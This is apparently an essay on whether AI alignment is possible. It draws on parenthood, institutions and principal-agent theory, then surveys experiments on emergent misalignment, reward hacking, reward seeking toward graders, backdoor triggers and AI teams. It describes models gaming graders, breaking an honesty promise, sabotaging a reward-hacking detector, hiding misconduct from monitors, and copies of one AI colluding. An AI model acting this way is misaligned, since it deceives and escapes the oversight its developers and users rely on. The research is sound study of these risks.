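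In *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, Mossakowski and Grass (2026) propose a policy based on a similar idea, in which people gradually loosen their control over a developing AI and eventually negotiate with it as an independent being. They fear that permanent control would provoke the rebellion it is supposed to prevent.

Parents can let a grown child go his own way because he is one person among billions, with human feelings and roughly human abilities, so the damage is usually limited if he turns out badly. A superintelligence that rejected human values could do unlimited damage, so giving it the freedom that good parents give their children might be a terrible safety policy. A child who thoughtfully abandons his parents' values can be a success by Gopnik's standard, but he may be a failure when judged by alignment with his parents'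 interests.

Gopnik's view of care is also awkward for Hinton's analogy, because good mothers prepare their babies to do without them, whereas humanity would remain the baby indefinitely. The word "controlled" is also misleading, because a baby can summon his mother at night but can't choose his food, refuse a vaccination or replace her. Hinton accepts that people would no longer be in charge. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who spoke at the same conference, told Egan that nobody should have to give up their dignity, and called for AI that preserves human agency. Emmett Shear, who runs an alignment company, preferred collaboration between people and AI.

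Many people would presumably prefer an AI that treated humanity as a good mother treats her child to extinction, but would still want something better. An adult caring for an ageing parent may be a closer model, because the parent came first, raised the carer and has long-standing wishes that the carer can respect. Such care has a mixed record. Yongjie Yon and colleagues estimated in 2017 that about one in six older people had suffered some form of abuse in the past year, though relatives were not responsible for all of it. Natural selection also probably favoured devotion to the old less strongly than devotion to the young.

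Parenthood refutes the strong claim that no general intelligence will reliably serve another that is far weaker and cannot punish it. In the worked example above, this should lower the probability that alignment is possible only between near equals, but only somewhat, because neighbours and courts watch parents even when babies can't, and because an adult's advantage over a baby may be small compared with a superintelligence's advantage over an adult. Parenthood also doesn't show whether the weaker party can create its own protector, as people would have to, because babies are born to mothers already shaped by millions of years of selection.

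## Evidence from institutions

Babies do not design their mothers, but people do design institutions, and often ones far more powerful than themselves. Unarmed taxpayers fund an army, for example, and small savers entrust their money to a bank that could easily cheat them. The soldiers and bankers are presumably about as honest as the people in the lost-wallet and dice experiments, which means often but not always. Some of these organizations have nevertheless served much the same purpose for centuries. This suggests another argument:

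1. Every institution consists of people who are not fully trustworthy.
2. Some institutions have reliably served a stated purpose for a long time.
3. So people can build a trustworthy whole from parts that are not fully trustworthy.

If the argument carries over to AI, developers may not need a perfectly aligned system. They could arrange several flawed systems, together with people, so that each limits the harm the others can do.

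### Pay, effort and monitoring

Economists call the difficulty of getting someone else to act in your interests the principal-agent problem. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) points out that if the principal, who delegates the job, and the agent, who does it, both look after their own interests, the agent will sometimes do things the principal would not want. It divides the resulting cost into what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on reassuring the principal (called bonding), and the loss that remains.

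Suppose a café owner hires a manager for £300 a week. Before her wages, the café earns on average £1,000 a week if she works hard and £600 if she doesn't. She would need at least £100 a week extra to make the hard work worthwhile to her. The owner can't tell from the takings how hard she works, because they also depend on the weather. If he pays her the same wage regardless, she has no financial reason to work hard, and he keeps £300 a week instead of £700.

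He could make surprise visits, at a cost of £150 each, and refuse to pay her for any week in which he catches her slacking. Slacking would then save her £100 of effort but risk £300, so she does at least as well by working hard if the chance of a visit is at least one in three. Visiting one week in three costs him £50 a week on average. Suppose she also spends £10 a week on keeping accounts to show him, and gives her friends £20 of free coffee, which he tolerates because preventing it would cost more. The agency costs are £50 + £10 + £20 = £80 a week. He keeps £630, much more than £300, although her aims haven't changed.

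More generally, the threat of punishment deters a selfish agent if

*pdL* ≥ *g*

Here *p* is the chance of a check, *d* is the chance that a check detects misconduct, *L* is what the agent loses if caught, and *g* is what the agent gains from misconduct. In the café, *d* is 1 and the condition is 1/3 × 1 × £300 ≥ £100.

Stronger incentives aren't always better. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) cites two examples from economics. A school that pays teachers according to test scores gets more test practice and less teaching of whatever the tests don't measure. A garage that pays mechanics for each completed repair encourages them to recommend unnecessary repairs. A fixed salary can work better in such jobs because it doesn't draw effort away from what can't be measured.

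Jensen and Meckling considered the corporation a great success despite its agency costs, because millions of people continue to entrust their savings to managers voluntarily. This is evidence that corporations are aligned with investors' interests, but it is little evidence of alignment with anyone else's, since a cigarette company can serve its shareholders well while its products kill its customers. Jensen and Meckling also warned against treating a firm as a person with intentions, and compared its behaviour to that of a market, which results from many people's bargains. A well-run company is therefore an existence proof that an arrangement between people can serve a target, but it isn't an example of a mind that wants to serve one.

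### What contracts leave out

Even a careful principal can't write down everything he wants. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a seemingly complete contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Neither side means that the seller must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas. People leave terms out of contracts because they don't foresee some situations, find others too expensive to write about, or expect that no court could verify what had happened. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that the rules for scoring an AI's behaviour in training are incomplete for similar reasons, and that developers should therefore expect gaps in them.

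"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" gives the example of a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. If a vase is in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward doesn't depend on the vase. A human worker with the same contract walks around the vase because she knows she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. Courts, customs and her own conscience add these unwritten terms to her contract.

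Developers couldn't solve this by giving the robot a list of the unwritten terms, because the terms vary with the situation. If the boxes contain urgent supplies for trauma patients, the worker should probably break the vase if it is in her way. If the patients believe that the vase is sacred, perhaps she shouldn't. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that an AI needs to predict what the surrounding community would condemn, and count that against an action when it chooses what to do.

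Predicting what people expect of one another has turned out to be easier than it looked in 2018, because language models learn it from human writing. But a model can predict these expectations correctly and still give them too little weight when it acts.

*AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, also stresses what AI systems lack. Social norms and institutions make it tolerably safe to delegate work to people, but they do not yet constrain AI systems, which act quickly, on a large scale and in ways that are hard to follow. The paper calls for social scientists to help improve human supervision and lists five bottlenecks: supervisors' judgements are biased and depend on context, their values conflict, their attention is limited, they are poor at working out what would have happened otherwise, and they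 often lack the expertise to check an answer. If the paper is right about norms and institutions, centuries of successful delegation to people are weak evidence about AI until somebody builds equivalents for AI systems.

### Fraud and coups

Institutions also fail more often than people who rely on them tend to notice. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) estimate that 10% of large publicly traded firms commit securities fraud in an average year, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 14%. They also estimate that only a third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times.

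"How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?" uses the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002 to estimate how many frauds go undetected. Andersen's former clients faced extra scrutiny, which made it more likely that someone would discover frauds already under way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that investigators found fraud at 9% of these clients and 3% of other firms. If the two groups were equally dishonest, ordinary scrutiny caught at most a third of the frauds, since even the extra scrutiny probably missed some. The method would overestimate hidden fraud if Andersen's clients had been more dishonest than other firms.

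A one-in-three chance of detection is a weak deterrent. By the formula above, fraud would be profitable whenever the gain was more than a third of the penalty. Yet about 90% of large firms do not commit securities fraud in a given year, so something besides fear of punishment is probably holding people back, such as honesty or a lack of opportunity.

Armies are a harder test, because they could overpower the governments they serve. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by soldiers or other state elites to remove the chief executive, and counts it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. *Coups and regimes*, which draws on Powell and Thyne's data, reports 491 attempts since 1950, of which 245 succeeded. The same period covers more than 12,000 country-years (one country for one year),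 so there were about four attempts and two successes per 100.

The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* counts differently and has larger totals, listing 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. Powell and Thyne leave out plots, partly because governments sometimes invent them to justify repression. They also leave out cases where leaders illegally extend their own power, which are failures of institutions but not of the army's obedience. Soldiers lead most coups and civilians only a few (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre 2026, *Coup leaders*), so these figures are mainly about armies.

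At a 2% annual rate of successful coups, 1 − 0.98^50 = 64% of countries would have at least one in 50 years if all faced the same risk. But the risk is very uneven. Bolivia has had 23 attempts since 1950, while many countries have had none. Soldiers who seize power can also face coups by other soldiers. Niger's military rulers, who took over in 2023, faced an apparent coup attempt on 29 August 2026, with several hours of fighting in the capital, according to allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026).

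Institutions have also succeeded in restraining powerful people. India and Pakistan divided the colonial army between them in 1947. Pakistan's generals have seized power several times since, while India's never have. The officers had similar training, so the political institutions around them probably explain much of the difference. Courts can also restrain people more powerful than judges. In 1974 the US Supreme Court, which commands no troops, ordered President Nixon to hand over incriminating tapes. He obeyed and resigned about two weeks later.

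So the argument's second premise is true of some institutions, but not of institutions in general. India's army shows that people can build a powerful organization that reliably obeys those it serves, but people failed to do this in Pakistan, where they started with much the same material.

### An agent much abler than its principal

The economist Robin Hanson argues for optimism about AI based on how people behave when they act as agents for others. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano fears that AI systems will seek influence and game whatever standards people apply to them, until people lose control. Hanson replies in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this fear doesn't fit the large economic literature on agency failures. In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong responds that human agents also betray their principals when they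 can get away with it. He thinks Hanson's argument relies entirely on institutions or rivals being able to stop AI systems from abusing their position.

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, found little evidence that would settle the matter. Economists' models almost never include an agent who is smarter than the principal. After a long search and conversations with several specialists, Carlier and Davidson knew of only two papers that did. Most models also assume that contracts are enforceable and that the principal knows every action available to the agent. These models therefore leave out cases like a café owner who doesn't check whether his manager has hacked the till because he has never heard of hacking.

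Carlier and Davidson add that competition might limit what AI agents can take for themselves, because copying an AI is much easier than training another worker. But Christiano told them that his scenario doesn't require AI agents to take unusually large amounts, since ordinary gains could accumulate until AI systems had more influence over the future than people.

The literature doesn't settle the question, so we have to look at what makes human institutions work. They seem to rely on rough equality of power, slow action, many independent people and the threat of punishment.

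Rough equality matters even in an army. The army as a whole could defeat an unarmed government, but no single soldier could, and a general who orders a coup needs thousands of others to cooperate. An AI much more capable than people might not need anyone's cooperation.

Plots are hard to keep secret when each conspirator decides independently whether to report them. If each of 20 conspirators has a 10% chance of reporting the plot, the chance that none of them does is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If the conspirators are 20 copies of one AI in the same situation, they will probably all report it or all keep quiet, so the chance of silence could be close to 90%.

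A fraud or a coup usually takes long enough to prepare that an auditor or a journalist has some chance to notice. An AI might act in seconds, but its developers could preserve that chance by making it wait for approval before it did anything important. This would sacrifice much of the AI's speed, and it would help only if the person giving approval understood the plan.

Punishment depends on detection. If an AI can hide 99% of its misconduct from inspectors, *d* is 0.01, and even constant checks will deter it only if it stands to lose 100 times what it would gain. The AI must also have something to lose. Sekatskaya (2026) argues in *Against Coercion* that threats to modify or destroy an AI can work only if it values its own survival and people permanently keep an advantage over it in information and physical power. She doesn't expect that advantage to last, and proposes a mutually beneficial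 social contract between people and AI systems instead. Such a contract would still need a way to be enforced on the AI systems once they were much stronger than the people who signed it.

Dependence on people might keep AI systems helpful for a while. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models families of AI systems that share the same technology and can therefore all fail at once. If people repair the families that have helped them and neglect the others, helping people insures a family against such failures, and natural selection among AI systems favours some help. The benefit disappears if people can't tell which systems have helped, or if the systems become good enough at repairing themselves. Strong penalties can also backfire in the model when people judge AI systems imperfectly, because the penalties may favour systems that only appear to comply.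 Lo and Zhao call a system aligned if it spends resources on serving people, so even their favourable result doesn't show what the systems aim for.

People could arrange most of these conditions for AI systems of roughly human ability. They could use several different systems, limit what each may do, and shut down any that cheat. Institutions are therefore fairly good evidence that people could safely use imperfect AI systems of this kind. They are much weaker evidence that people could safely use a single system far more capable than everyone who monitors it.

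### AI systems that check one another

An optimist can reply that AI could help people monitor AI systems. AI inspectors could be as fast and clever as the systems they inspect, which would restore rough equality, at least among the machines. Hinton similarly expects good AI mothers to restrain a rogue one.

The inspectors would also need to be independent. If three auditors each miss 10% of frauds for unrelated reasons, all three will miss only one fraud in 1,000. If they all miss the same frauds, that rises to one in ten. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that if AI systems do alignment research, existing methods for supervising them, such as having AI systems debate each other, may fail because nobody has a good way to combine evidence from sources that tend to make the same mistakes. Using models from different companies would help, though these models learn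 from much of the same text.

A group of AI systems can also behave worse than one of its members would alone, even if none of them intends harm. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. Each team had a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The manager divided the work, and the programmers could not message one another.

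In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people, which brought the average cost to at least (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500)/100 = $1,445.

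Teams running on Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, wrote programs that caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than programs written by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models and 5 points or less for the two weakest. In a second task, the agents built a program to recommend news articles, the most popular of which were mostly misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. How a model behaved alone, or in a team on one kind of task, was therefore a poor guide to how a team would behave on another.

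Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams concentrated on their own parts and were less likely to test the whole program. As a result, they were less likely to discover that it would send dying patients home, and those that did were less likely to try to fix it. Across the five models, these three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the single agents' advantage. The same differences explained the results of the news task less well.

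Several obvious remedies were unreliable. Having agents review one another's work did not close the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and a group chat helped only some of the models. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a document of safety requirements for the whole system and made one programmer responsible for meeting them, with authority to change anyone's code. This brought teams up to the single agents' level on the sepsis task, and within a few points of it on the news task for every model but one. A similar arrangement, with an independent ethics lead, worked best when teams running on an older model wrote consulting proposals.

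Human organizations use much the same remedy when they give a ship a captain or a building site a safety officer. It seems to have worked here because the agent in charge was willing to do the job. All the agents were copies of models that Anthropic had already trained to behave well, and none was working against the others. Srinivasan and colleagues found a way to keep a team about as safe as its members are individually, but they did not test whether a team could restrain members with different goals. A company can appoint an honest employee to watch a few crooked ones, but a team made up of copies of one scheming AI would have no honest member to appoint.

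## Experiments on trained AI systems

Whether a team of AI systems has an honest member depends on the goals its members acquired in training. Researchers can study these goals by training a model in a known way and testing it in situations its training did not cover. The results also help show which analogy fits trained models better.

The evolution analogy predicts that a model will acquire proxies for whatever its training rewards. In a new setting where a proxy no longer serves the intended aim, the model would still follow the proxy, just as people kept their taste for sugar after they invented soft drinks. The human-learning analogy, which Pope and Turner prefer, compares training to growing up. It predicts that the values a model absorbs in training will carry over to new settings, as a girl who learned at home not to steal usually doesn't steal at work. Bad values would carry over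 too, as a boy who grows up among swindlers may take what he learned into every job he has.

### Agents that ran past the coin

In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels. The agent earned a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the right end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent dodged obstacles as skilfully as before but usually ran past the coin to the right end of the level.

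In another of their games, the agent earned reward by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had more chests than keys, so collecting every key helped the agent earn more reward. In levels with more keys than chests, it kept collecting keys it didn't need.

Both agents competently pursued the wrong thing, as the evolution analogy predicts. But when Langosco and colleagues also moved the coin in a small share of the training levels, the agent missed it less often. The agents knew only their game, so they could not have known what their developers wanted. A language model could probably guess from the name CoinRun that the game is about coins.

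Researchers are still working out which proxy an agent will learn. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) compared more than 100 sequences of training tasks and tested the resulting agents in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. It found that salient features strongly influence what agents do in these environments. An agent may therefore pursue a colour or a direction partly because it is easy to notice.

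### Misconduct that spreads

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a language model on one task can also change how it behaves on unrelated ones. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. In each of the 6,000 examples, a user asked for code and received code with a security flaw that the answer didn't mention. They then asked the model eight open questions about unrelated subjects, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. It gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The rate was lower on a wider set of questions.

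The researchers also trained a model on the same flawed code, but in this version the users said they needed it for a class on computer security. That model did not become generally hostile, so the flawed code itself apparently did not cause the hostility. The model trained without that explanation seems to have learned something like the character of a programmer who would secretly hand over bad code, and then to have applied that character to everything else.

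We would have expected from the evolution analogy that the model would learn a narrow proxy, such as a preference for flawed code. Instead, the training changed its whole character, which fits the human-learning analogy better, although the change was for the worse.

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar spread of misconduct in more realistic training. They studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating the scoring process, for example by making a program's tests pass without doing the work. They gave a model documents describing such cheats and then trained it by reinforcement learning on some of Anthropic's real coding tasks, chosen because it was possible to cheat on them. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave more in tests for quite different kinds of misconduct. In one test, the researchers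 asked it to help build a tool for detecting reward hacking. It tried to undermine the project in 12% of attempts, and its tools were on average about 65% as effective as those of a model that hadn't learned to cheat.

Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chat but not in all of its work as an agent. Three other measures were more effective: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating on these tasks was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. With that instruction, the model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its other misconduct fell by 75–90%. The reason may be similar to why a child who bluffs in a card game that allows bluffing doesn't come to think of herself as a liar.

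Inoculation prompting is only a partial remedy. It leaves the cheating in place, and *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which it still led to undesirable behaviour in new settings.

### Good conduct that spreads

If bad character can spread from a narrow set of examples, good character might too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* by training two models with the same amount of computation. One received only standard reinforcement learning data. For the other, they replaced 5% of that data with conversations in which the model was rewarded for showing 15 desirable traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. In one example, a user asks about a medical study that the model has supposedly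 cited, and a good answer is for the model to admit that it can't verify the study.

The researchers then gave both models 53 alignment tests that others had designed independently. The model with the extra conversations did better on 44 of them, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Its improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and its decline was significant on 3.

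In a narrower experiment, all the extra conversations were about health. The resulting model improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of cheating in code and of deception. The researchers also trained models to give bad medical advice, and the one that had learned the desirable traits kept more of its good conduct than the comparison model.

This is good evidence that developers can strengthen desirable behaviour well beyond the situations they train on. It is weaker evidence about motives, because a model that had only become better at working out what testers like would also score higher.

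### Models that side with their grader

Suppose you want to know whether a waiter cares about his customers or about his tips. As long as good service earns good tips, you can't tell by watching him. But you could lead him to believe that the customers want a slow meal and that the tips depend on speed, and then see how fast he brings the food.

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, did much the same with language models. They wanted to measure reward seeking, which they define as the extent to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's work.

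The researchers wrote descriptions of fictional worlds in which, for example, the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. A language model turned each description of a preference into roughly 4,600 documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another on documents with the two preferences swapped. If the copies wrote different code, the difference showed whose preference mattered more to the model.

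The documents had to include both the users' preference and the grader's. In earlier trials with only one preference, models assumed that everyone else shared it, so a model that wanted to please users might adopt the grader's style for their sake. The researchers also avoided stating the grader's preference in the model's instructions, because models can recognize a conflict between the grader's and users' preferences as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

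To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please.

They then applied the method to copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later copies sided with the grader more than earlier ones, while their preferences among the other authorities changed comparatively little.

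In the most striking test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking that promise.

| Copy of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 68 |

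The last column compares odds because percentages have little room to change near 0 or 100. A rate of 87% means odds of 87 to 13, or 6.7, and 9% means 9 to 91, or about 0.099. Dividing the first by the second gives 68. For their coding tests, Højmark and colleagues use the logarithm of this ratio, which would be 4.2 for the late copy and 0.75 for the early one.

The late copy had broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents, so they didn't make it dishonest. The belief that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour. Someone who saw only the 9% figure might have thought that the model had become fairly honest, when its honesty depended on the reward it expected.

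Training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests had a similar effect, raising the average shift in its behaviour towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

Newer models also show signs of reward seeking. Early in training, copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check. A monitor that reads the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the instructions nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

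But vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published copies from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find this effect. Olmo 3 presumably had much less of this training than o3, which might explain the difference, but nobody has tested that explanation.

### Why a trait spreads during training

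*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats a model as a collection of patterns that compete to influence its actions. Training strengthens a pattern to the extent that it leads to behaviour that gets it selected. A motive that leads to high scores can therefore spread even if no developer wants it to.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a way to measure the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. The method gives researchers a shared way to test what have so far been mostly qualitative arguments about why traits spread. *Physics of RL*, for example, argues that more varied training makes reward seeking more likely.

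In an invented example, a model trains on 1,000 tasks. It can succeed at a task through a habit that suits that kind of task, or through reward seeking, which means working out what the grader will reward. Each success makes reward seeking and the habit for that kind of task 1% stronger, and reward seeking starts with only one ten-thousandth of the strength of each habit. If all the tasks are of one kind, reward seeking and the habit grow equally fast, so reward seeking stays negligible by comparison. If there are 100 kinds of task with ten tasks each, every habit grows by a factor of only 1.01^10, or about 1.1. Reward seeking applies to all 1,000 tasks, so it grows by a factor of 1.01^1000, or about 21,000, and ends up nearly twice as strong as any of the habits.

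The example is crude because it credits reward seeking even when a habit produced the behavior. *Physics of RL* uses a more careful mathematical model, in which enough variety in training can make reward seeking dominant no matter how unlikely it is at the start.

Like reward seeking, trying to do what users want works in nearly every kind of task, so varied training should strengthen both motives. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* therefore emphasizes the motives a model has before reinforcement learning begins. Rewards depend on what a model does, not directly on why it does it, and patterns that are already strong tend to get stronger.

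Suppose that, in the invented example, concern for users starts out ten times as strong as reward seeking. If the grader always rewards what users want, both grow at the same rate and concern for users keeps its lead. If the grader is wrong about a quarter of the 1,000 tasks, reward seeking gets 250 more successes, so it grows by an extra factor of 1.01^250, or about 12, and overtakes concern for users. On these assumptions, developers can help by giving the model good motives early and by making fewer grading mistakes.

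### An aim that evolution never gave humans

The usual lesson drawn from evolution is that training a system toward a goal doesn't give it that goal. Reward seeking is a different kind of failure, because a model that seeks a high score pursues almost exactly what its training rewards.

Inner alignment has succeeded in this case, though the model's aim is not quite what the developers intended. The closest human equivalent is the rare person who reads about inclusive fitness and sets out to maximize it.

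Humans and models probably differ here because of what they could know while they were being shaped. Our ancestors had no concept of inclusive fitness, so natural selection could not give them a desire for it. A language model learns about graders and reinforcement learning from text before its first graded task. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward seeking as a simple goal that requires no extra reasoning about means. It places reward seeking in a wider family of "fitness-seeking" aims, which target whatever gets a pattern of thought selected.

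This difference affects which remedies might work. Moving the coin helped because an agent that runs to the right scores lower when the coin is on the left. Training in more situations may not expose a reward seeker, because it tries to find out what earns a high score in each one. *Physics of RL* suggests that more variety might even encourage reward seeking. A better grader would improve a reward seeker's conduct, but only while the model believed it was being graded.

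A model might also please its grader as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to its aims. Højmark and colleagues count this as reward seeking too, and their method can't distinguish it from a desire for reward for its own sake. The difference could matter a great deal later, because a model that pleased graders only to protect another aim would have no reason to continue once they lost their power over it.

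Evolution's example therefore covers only one way training can go wrong. Someone who looked only for preferences that depart from what training selected for, like the human taste for ice cream, might miss a failure in a model with a very accurate representation of its own training.

### Is present conduct better evidence than evolution?

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that people need not rely on evolution, because they can now observe AI systems directly. They say that if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that training produces alien desires, existing models should show some sign of this. (This Barnett is Matthew, a founder of the AI company Mechanize, not Peter Barnett, who imagined a god breeding humans.)

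Yudkowsky and Soares list cases of misconduct, including cheating on coding tasks, extreme flattery, antisemitic outbursts and blackmail in a test. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are all recognizably human vices, and that they are rare. Millions of people use AI systems every day in situations that were not in the training data, and hardly anyone catches a system plotting to kill everyone. A system could always be hiding its motives, but so could a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office, and we assume the colleague is being generous unless we have specific evidence of a plot.

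Like Pope, they think that human upbringing is a better guide than evolution. A person who grows up where everyone considers lending money at interest immoral will very probably think so too.

In a point-by-point reply on the forum LessWrong, S.K. disputes that the misconduct is only human. For example, GPT-4o developed a persona obsessed with spirals, an interest few people share. Upbringing is also less reliable than the lending example suggests, since many people have had affairs in societies that strongly condemned them. And humanlike motives would not be enough to make AI safe, because ordinary human motives did not prevent Germans from supporting the Nazis. The evidence about people with great power supports the same conclusion.

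The more basic reply concerns ability. S.K. points out that no known model could survive without people or take over the world, so a model with bad aims would gain nothing by trying. A reader of Barnett and colleagues similarly argues that some failures may appear only in very capable systems, just as humans began to limit their families only after they had become very capable. (Foragers also limited their families, so the example is less clear than it looks.)

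Suppose someone claims that a rope will hold a child but not an adult. The claim predicts that children will climb the rope safely, so their climbs are little evidence about whether it will hold an adult. But the claim can be tested by having heavier and heavier people try the rope near the ground. Barnett and colleagues recommend something like this for AI. They expect systems to pass through many stages between harmless and all-powerful. Microsoft, for example, has an intermediate level of power, since it is hard to shut down but can't conquer the world. They expect developers to find and correct problems at each stage.

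An AI might know whether it is being tested and whether it is strong enough to resist correction, and it could change its behavior accordingly. Gradual testing should therefore work well for faults that a system doesn't hide, but less well for those it has a reason to hide.

The behavior of current AI systems still seems better evidence than evolution about what current methods produce, because it comes from those methods. But the late copy of o3 kept its promise when it thought honesty was to its advantage, so good behavior can depend on the wrong motive even in systems far too weak to take over. The motive was not necessarily alien, since many students study only what will be on the exam.

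### Choosing models by their test scores

Evolution may be a better analogy for the AI industry than for a single training run. Developers and customers keep the models that do well on tests, and these influence later models through their data, design or weights. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) models this process.

Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs. Every belief has one number for how good it looks on an alignment test and another for how much good it really does. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it looks good but does harm. In the simplest version, both numbers follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a correlation of *ρ* between them. The expected share of deceptive beliefs before selection is

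1/4 − arcsin(*ρ*)/(2π)

This gives 25% if the test is useless (*ρ* = 0), about 10% if it is very good (*ρ* = 0.8), and zero if it is perfect (*ρ* = 1).

Models with better test scores were more likely to leave copies in the next generation. Eicher ran each version of the simulation 50 times. With a useless test, the deceptive share rose from the expected 25% to an average of about 35%, because selection tends to remove beliefs that look bad, and half of those that look good do harm when the test is useless. With a perfect test, the deceptive share stayed at zero.

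Another version drew beliefs from beneficial, neutral and deceptive groups. When the deceptive group supplied 10% of the initial beliefs, about 32% of the final beliefs were deceptive. This increase probably exaggerates the effect of selection, because the final count also includes harmful beliefs from the other groups.

Eicher also tried several remedies. Updating the test to target common deceptive beliefs did not help by itself and reduced the good that the models did. Steadily improving the match between test results and real value reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered test scores. Doing both while allowing random changes to the models' beliefs worked best. The deceptive share was 8.7 points lower than in the comparison runs, the models did more good, and their test scores were about the same.

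The simulation didn't use a real model, and its simulated beliefs don't combine into plans or include any knowledge of the test. It therefore can't show how a reward seeker would behave. It does show that the results depend on the test, since the same selection process gives bad results with a useless test and good results with a perfect one.

### From particular methods to what is possible

None of these failures shows that alignment is impossible, because each came from a particular training method, and some disappeared after a slight change to that method. For instance, training a model on flawed code did not make it hostile when the users in the training examples had a good reason to ask for such code.

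A success could settle more, since one aligned model would be an existence proof, but good test results can't easily show that a model is aligned. Suppose a model behaves well in all 3,000 situations in a test. If it misbehaved in one of every 1,000 situations on average, it would have only about a 5% chance (0.999^3000) of doing that. So its failure rate is probably below one in 1,000, but only in situations like those in the test. Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write flawed code only when a request contained a certain trigger. The model gave hostile answers to other questions only when the trigger was present, so a test with a million questions could have missed the problem if none contained the trigger.

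OpenAI's experiment with desirable traits is evidence that developers can move a model towards a target of their choice. Trustworthy humans can't provide this evidence, because natural selection doesn't choose traits in advance. Jagadeesh and colleagues chose 15 traits and then trained a model to show more of them. On conversations held back for testing, the trained model scored 0.607 out of 1, which was well short of the maximum but higher than the 0.406 scored by the model without this training.
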